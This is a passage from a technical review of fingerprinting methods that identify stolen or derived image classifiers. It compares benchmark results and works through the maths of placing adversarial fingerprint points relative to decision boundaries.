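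The scoring may differ too. Yang and colleagues define the AUC in terms of the matching rate, the share of test inputs for which a model returns the expected label. If they scored the universal fingerprint this way, they left out both the full class scores and the encoder that the original method uses. Neither of the 2026 papers describes how this fingerprint was scored. Geng and colleagues describe Peng's encoder in their review of earlier work, but they may not have used it.

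They also limited every method to 200 queries per test, which in the original procedure produces only one of the 20 fingerprints used for a verdict. Fewer queries would make the scores noisier, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a drop from 1.0 to 0.732.

At least one of the published figures may be a misprint. For the ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, Geng and colleagues report an AUC of 0.721 with a standard deviation of 0.061 for both the universal fingerprint and IPGuard.

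### Comparison with simpler fingerprints

The new benchmarks also compare the universal fingerprint with a simple method from Godinot and colleagues, which tests whether a suspect model repeats the protected model's natural mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the universal fingerprint did better on all three image datasets, scoring 0.850 against 0.723 on CIFAR-10, though the difference on CIFAR-100 was small (0.806 against 0.802). Geng and colleagues found that the simple method did better in nine of eleven comparisons. However, they describe it as using adversarial examples made from misclassified images, not the misclassified images themselves, so the two papers may have tested different versions.

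Even if the two methods performed equally well, the simple one would be more practical. Yang and colleagues needed only 20 seconds to prepare it for a ResNet-18, while the universal fingerprint takes hours.

The universal fingerprint outperformed IPGuard more consistently. It had the higher AUC on all three image datasets in one benchmark and in nine of eleven comparisons in the other. The two exceptions were the suspicious tie on Fashion-MNIST and a MobileNet-V2 on CIFAR-10, where IPGuard's AUC was 0.821 and the universal fingerprint's was 0.749.

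The same four researchers wrote both 2026 papers, so the benchmarks don't independently confirm each other. The researchers also had more reason to tune their own methods than rival methods, and in each paper their method has the highest overall AUC on every dataset. Rerunning the original procedure on the same models, with full class scores and the encoder, would show how much of the shortfall comes from the modifications and how much from the scoring.

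## How far past the boundary a fingerprint should lie

An adversarial example just past the protected model's decision boundary makes a fingerprint specific to that model, because another network's boundary is unlikely to run through the same place. But even a little fine-tuning can restore the example's original label. A longer perturbation moves the example further past the boundary, so it keeps its new label through larger changes to the model. Independent models are then more likely to give it that label too.

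Because of this conflict, Cao and colleagues designed IPGuard to choose points near the boundary but not on it. They found that the fast gradient sign method puts points too far from the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's search balanced the two properties about as well as IPGuard, but took about 20 minutes to find one point for an ImageNet classifier, compared with 76 seconds for IPGuard.

In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) perturbed CIFAR-10 images and counted how often other networks gave the same wrong label as the protected model. With a perturbation size limit of 0.01, models derived from the protected one matched it on 85% of the images and independent models on 42%. With a limit of 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. The larger limit made derived models match more often, but it also narrowed the gap between the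 two groups from 43 points to 23.

### AnaFP's interval

Yang and colleagues calculate how far past the boundary each point should lie. Their method, AnaFP, starts from an anchor, a training image that the protected model classifies with high confidence. It uses Carlini and Wagner's search to find the minimum perturbation δ, multiplies δ by a stretch factor τ, and adds the result to the anchor. At τ = 1 the point lies on the boundary. DeepFool's usual overshoot corresponds to τ = 1.02.

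The lower bound on τ comes from requiring the fingerprint to keep its new label when the protected model is modified. Let ε be the largest change that any modification makes to any raw class score at the fingerprint. In the worst case, the new label's score falls by ε and the original label's score rises by ε, so the new label needs a lead of more than 2ε before the modification. This lead is zero on the boundary and grows by about c per unit of distance beyond it, where c is the length of the lead's gradient at the boundary point. The fingerprint lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ past the boundary, so c(τ − 1)‖δ‖ must exceed 2ε.

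The upper bound comes from uniqueness. Let m be the smallest lead that any independent model gives the anchor's original label. Let L be the largest change in any independent model's list of raw scores, per unit of distance, between the anchor and the fingerprint. The fingerprint is τ‖δ‖ away from the anchor, so no score changes by more than Lτ‖δ‖. Even if the original label's score falls by that much and a rival's rises by as much, the original label survives as long as 2Lτ‖δ‖ is less than m. Solving both conditions for τ gives

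$$1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{c\,\|\delta\|} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m}{2L\,\|\delta\|}$$

Suppose ‖δ‖ = 0.5, c = 8, ε = 0.6, m = 6 and L = 4. The lower bound on τ is 1 + 1.2/4 = 1.3 and the upper bound is 6/4 = 1.5, so the fingerprint must lie between 0.15 and 0.25 past the boundary. If a harsher modification raises ε to 1.0 or more and the other values stay the same, the lower bound is at least 1.5 and no τ works.

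The shift ε depends on where the fingerprint lies, so the lower bound depends on τ. AnaFP therefore tries 500 values of τ between 1 and the upper bound and computes the lower bound for each. Of the values that satisfy both conditions, it picks the one farthest from its nearer bound. If ε stayed at 0.6 in the example, it would pick τ = 1.4. If no value satisfies both conditions, AnaFP discards the anchor.

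### What the derivation assumes

The lower bound assumes that the lead is linear between the boundary and the fingerprint, and that δ meets the boundary at a right angle, as a true minimum perturbation does. If δ meets it at a slant, the lead grows more slowly than c. With the average cosine of 0.14 measured for DeepFool on a ResNet-18, the lower bound in the example would rise from 1.3 to about 3.1, far above the upper bound. Carlini and Wagner's search took about half of AnaFP's 33 minutes on a ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues suggest DeepFool as a faster substitute, but that looks risky on large networks.

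The proof also compares the new label only with the original one. If the anchor was a cat and the protected model labels the fingerprint "dog", the lower bound prevents a modified copy from labeling it "cat". The copy could still label it "fox", and the fingerprint would no longer match. A full guarantee would require the new label to lead every other class by more than 2ε.

The upper bound is stricter than necessary. It requires independent models to keep the original label, although a different wrong label would serve the owner just as well. The factor of 2 is also too large. L limits the l2 norm of the change in the whole list of scores, so two scores can't both change by the full amount, and their difference changes by at most √2 times the limit. Replacing 2 with √2 would raise the upper bound in the example from 1.5 to 2.1, and a valid τ would then exist for the harsher modification.

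Finally, ε must hold for every possible copy, and m and L must hold for every possible independent model. Nobody can check this, so Yang and colleagues estimated the values from their own set of six independent models and six models derived through fine-tuning and distillation.

### Relaxing the bounds

Using the most extreme values from those models could leave too few fingerprints, so AnaFP uses quantiles for m and L. In Yang and colleagues' strictest setting, 10% of the independent models' leads fall below m, and 90% of their rates of change fall below L. The next table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as they relaxed both.

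| Quantiles for m and L | Valid fingerprints | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The last two settings did not give an AUC above 0.950, although Yang and colleagues write that every setting from 0.5 and 0.5 onward did. With only 11 fingerprints, the matching rate is noisy however good each one is, so the low AUC there doesn't mean that strict conditions select bad fingerprints.

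The best results came from settings where the formula's guarantee no longer holds. With both quantiles at 0.5, about half of the owner's independent models have a smaller lead than m, and about half change faster than L. In practice, the interval serves to rank and reject candidates.

Rejecting anchors that have no valid τ seems to matter more than the exact distance. When Yang and colleagues kept only anchors with a valid τ but chose the value closest to either bound, the AUC fell slightly. It fell further when they set τ to one bound for every anchor without checking the other. The protected model's lead on the anchor also matters. Anchors with a lead below 2.5 produced no valid fingerprints, those with a lead between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those with a larger lead produced 57.

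AnaFP's overall AUC was 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100 and 0.963 on MNIST. It was 0.926 for a network that classifies proteins represented as graphs, for which universal perturbations are not available. On CIFAR-10, AnaFP scored at least 0.978 against pruning, fine-tuning and adversarial training, but only 0.756 against distillation. On CIFAR-100, its score against distillation was 0.596, about the same as the universal fingerprint's. The owner's models included distilled copies, and ε was the largest shift among all the owner's derived models, so a few distilled copies evidently don't represent the others well.

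### What carries over to a universal perturbation

AnaFP's analysis covers per-image perturbations, each with its own δ and τ. Yang and colleagues don't extend it to a universal perturbation v, so the following is an inference from their formulas.

The stability condition is the same for a universal perturbation v. A new label survives if its lead exceeds the largest shift in that lead. But the same v gives different images different leads. In the earlier example of five images, v took the scores to −25, −18, −10, −0.2 and 4. If fine-tuning can shift a score by up to 12, only the first two images are sure to keep their new labels. Doubling v would take the scores to −55, −48, −40, −30.2 and −26, and all five would be safe. It would also push the first image more than four times as far past the boundary as stability requires, which would probably reduce uniqueness.

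The uniqueness condition mostly fails for universal perturbations because it limits the perturbation's full length, including the part that runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't help to cross it. AnaFP's example allows a length of 1.5 times the distance to the boundary, while a universal perturbation for CaffeNet was about 15 to 40 times that distance. Independent models often didn't keep the original label in the transfer experiments, so a universal fingerprint has to distinguish models by the particular new labels or scores.

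Stretching v separately for each image would mean it was no longer universal, but the owner can choose which images to use. The owner could add v to thousands of photographs and keep those whose new label also appears on modified copies of the owner's model but not on independent models. This would be AnaFP's rejection step without the stretching. Peng and colleagues chose images from clusters without considering how far v moved them past the boundary, so their results don't show how much such a selection would help.

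### Training examples to match copies only

Lukas and colleagues leave the distance to an optimiser. They look for "conferrable" examples, which receive the same wrong label from the protected model and its copies but not from independent models. The score for an example x and a wrong label t is

$$\text{Confer}(x,t) = P_{\text{derived}}(x,t)\,\big(1-P_{\text{independent}}(x,t)\big)$$

where each P is the share of models in that group that give x the label t. At the size limit of 0.01, the average score was about 0.85 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.49, and at 0.15 it was 0.24.

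Shares of labels have no useful gradient, so the search uses the average outputs of 18 derived and 18 independent networks instead. The owner has to train these networks first. The fingerprint includes only examples that score at least 0.95 on those 36 networks. The average of 0.49 comes from networks the search had not used, which means that much of the apparent uniqueness came from fitting the examples to the owner's networks.

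With a size limit of 0.025, independent models still matched on more than half of the examples, whereas random guessing among ten classes would match on 10%. Lukas and colleagues think this is partly because some classes are similar. The search often altered cat images so that they were classified as dogs, and an independent model that misclassifies such an image is also likely to label it a dog.

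The gap still perfectly separated ten copies retrained on the protected model's labels from ten independent models, with an AUC of 1.0. IPGuard scored 0.63 in the same test. Fine-tuning didn't remove the fingerprint, and pruning removed it only when it also ruined the copy's accuracy.

Two attacks removed the fingerprint. Adversarial training from scratch cut the matching rate to 15%, below the 75% the test required. The copies' accuracy was 89.75%, slightly above the protected model's 89.30%. The other attack started from a network trained on small ImageNet pictures and adapted it to CIFAR-10 using the protected model's labels. That network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass over the data, perhaps too soon to pick up the protected model's weaknesses.

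### Trajectories across several boundaries

A fingerprint can also use points at many distances. *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, does this with ADV-TRA, a 2024 method that moves an image towards another class in a series of steps and records the protected model's label after each. The steps get shorter as the image approaches the boundary, and the last one just crosses it. The same steps in reverse order then move the image further into the new class.

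For example, steps of 4, 2 and 1 followed by 1, 2 and 4 put points at distances 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 14 from the start. Suppose the protected model's boundary lies just before 7. If fine-tuning moves it to 7.5, only the point at 7 changes label, and the other five labels still match. If the boundary moves to 9, four still match. A fingerprint made only of the point at 7 would fail in both cases.

The points before the boundary do little to distinguish the fingerprinted model from independent ones, because most competent models also give them the original label. ADV-TRA compensates by chaining several trajectories, each starting where the previous one ended and moving toward another class. An independent model that didn't change its label at the first crossing will probably also label the start of the next trajectory differently from the fingerprinted model. Ten trajectories were enough for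 the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

A suspect model matches a chain if it disagrees with the protected model on fewer than half of the chain's points. On CIFAR-10, independent models with the protected model's architecture and training data matched 14% of the chains. Copies matched about 95% after light fine-tuning, 76% after fine-tuning with a reset layer, 68% after 80% pruning and 61% to 76% after adversarial training. The independent models include the hard cases missing from the main experiment by Peng and colleagues.

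ADV-TRA's AUC was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet. In the same tests, conferrable examples scored between 0.76 and 0.83, and the universal fingerprint between 0.85 and 0.92. ADV-TRA needs more queries, however, because each verdict requires a chain of many points. The method was weaker on ImageNet, where fine-tuning lowered the matching rate from 100% to below 50% within 12 epochs. After 90% pruning, copies matched no more often than some independent models, although the copies' accuracy had also collapsed.

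### Points near the meeting of all boundaries

IrisFP, by Geng and colleagues, moves the fingerprint to a different part of the boundary instead of further past it. It searches for a point where the protected model gives one class a slightly higher probability than the others, which are all about equal. With C classes and a bias b, the target probability for that class is 1/C + b, and the others share the rest. For CIFAR-10, b is 0.2, so one class gets 0.30 and the other nine get about 0.078 each.

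In raw scores, the favoured class then leads each rival by ln(0.30/0.078), or about 1.35. Unlike AnaFP's lower bound, this lead holds against every other class. By AnaFP's reasoning, the label stays the same if no score changes by more than about 0.67, half the lead. By comparison, a point where "cat" has 0.48 and "dog" has 0.52 has a lead of only 0.08. The size of the bias is still a trade-off. Geng and colleagues found that a smaller bias made the points too sensitive to shifts in the boundary, while a larger one made them less specific to the model.

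IrisFP then adds small perturbations to each point to make a group of five, each favouring a randomly chosen class. It tests the groups on nine derived and nine independent models and keeps the 40 that separate them best. Each group has its own threshold, set closer to the average match rate of whichever kind of model varies less. If derived models match 80% of a group on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and independent models match 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the threshold is 63%.

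The table compares IrisFP with ADV-TRA in the benchmark by Geng and colleagues, with a ResNet-18 as the protected model.

| Dataset | ADV-TRA, all copies | IrisFP, all copies | ADV-TRA, adversarially trained copies | IrisFP, adversarially trained copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.799 | 0.893 | 0.025 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.916 | 0.338 | 0.758 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.845 | 0.940 | 0.158 | 0.816 |
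| MNIST | 0.753 | 0.854 | 0.475 | 0.704 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.767 | 0.874 | 0.173 | 0.545 |

Much of IrisFP's lead comes from the adversarially trained copies, which make up a sixth of the total. Without them, ADV-TRA's average on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.95 and IrisFP's about 0.89, and ADV-TRA would also be slightly ahead on Fashion-MNIST. IrisFP had an advantage on these copies because the nine derived models it used to select groups included adversarially trained ones. ADV-TRA's AUC of 0.025 on them is hard to reconcile with the results of Xu and colleagues, in which adversarially trained copies matched far more often than independent models. Yang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.742 for the same method, dataset and kind of modification.

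The position of the points explains only a small part of IrisFP's success. On CIFAR-10, the original points alone had an AUC of 0.691, lower than the universal fingerprint's in the same benchmark. Selecting the best points raised it to 0.748, using selected groups with one common threshold raised it to 0.812, and using separate thresholds raised it to 0.893. IrisFP therefore depends heavily on the owner's other models. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was 0.792 with one model of each kind and 0.918 with twelve.

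### Natural mistakes

The simple method from Godinot and colleagues, which the literature calls AKH, does not require choosing a distance. It uses images that the protected model already misclassifies as fingerprints. These images lie on the wrong side of the boundary without any perturbation, and their distance from it is a result of training.

The owner gives up control over the distance. Fine-tuning may correct the model's label for an image that it misclassifies by a small margin. An image that it misclassifies by a large margin should be more stable, but it may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and then independent models could make the same mistake. A very accurate model also makes few mistakes, so the owner has few images to choose from.

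In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, AKH had an AUC of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 after pruning and 0.848 after fine-tuning, but 0.627 after adversarial training and 0.616 after distillation. Using unperturbed images therefore doesn't protect a fingerprint from adversarial training, probably because that training also moves the boundary near difficult natural images. AKH did better with a MobileNet-V2 as the protected model. In the benchmark by Geng and colleagues, it scored 0.860 on CIFAR-10 and 0.867 on CIFAR-100, second only to IrisFP.

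### When the copy performs a different task

All of these methods fail if the thief changes the model's task. For example, a thief can replace the last part of a stolen classifier with one that outlines objects in a picture, then train the result briefly. Most of the stolen weights remain, but the model no longer returns one label per image for the owner to compare.

Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniReFP*, reduce every output to a list of the classes present in the image. They perturb ten images together so that the protected model finds the same five classes in all of them and represents them similarly in its inner layers. The training also makes independent models give varied answers. The owner then measures how similar the suspect model's ten lists are to one another, and averages the result over ten such groups of images. Identical lists score 1, lists with no classes in common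 score 0, and a list containing only "cat" scores 0.69 against one containing "cat" and "dog".

The distance past any one boundary matters less here, because the test only checks whether the suspect model's outputs are consistent. It doesn't compare them with the protected model's outputs, so an independent model that assigned every perturbed image to the same few classes would look like a copy. Universal perturbations can make networks behave this way.

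UniReFP was tested on three image collections and three tasks: classification, object detection and outlining objects. When the copy switched tasks, the AUC was above 0.8 in all 18 cases and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. Pruning the stolen layers before the switch lowered some results to about 0.75. For copies that kept their original task, the overall AUC ranged from 0.817 to 0.957. On pet-breed classifiers, UniReFP scored 0.889 and AnaFP 0.945, so UniReFP's ability to handle task switches comes with some loss of accuracy when the task stays the same.

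Distillation remains the main weakness. UniReFP's AUC fell below 0.5 in three of nine cases: 0.445 for pet classification, 0.478 for classification on the COCO photographs and 0.260 for outlining pets. AnaFP scored 0.727 on distilled pet classifiers, the best of the six methods tested there.
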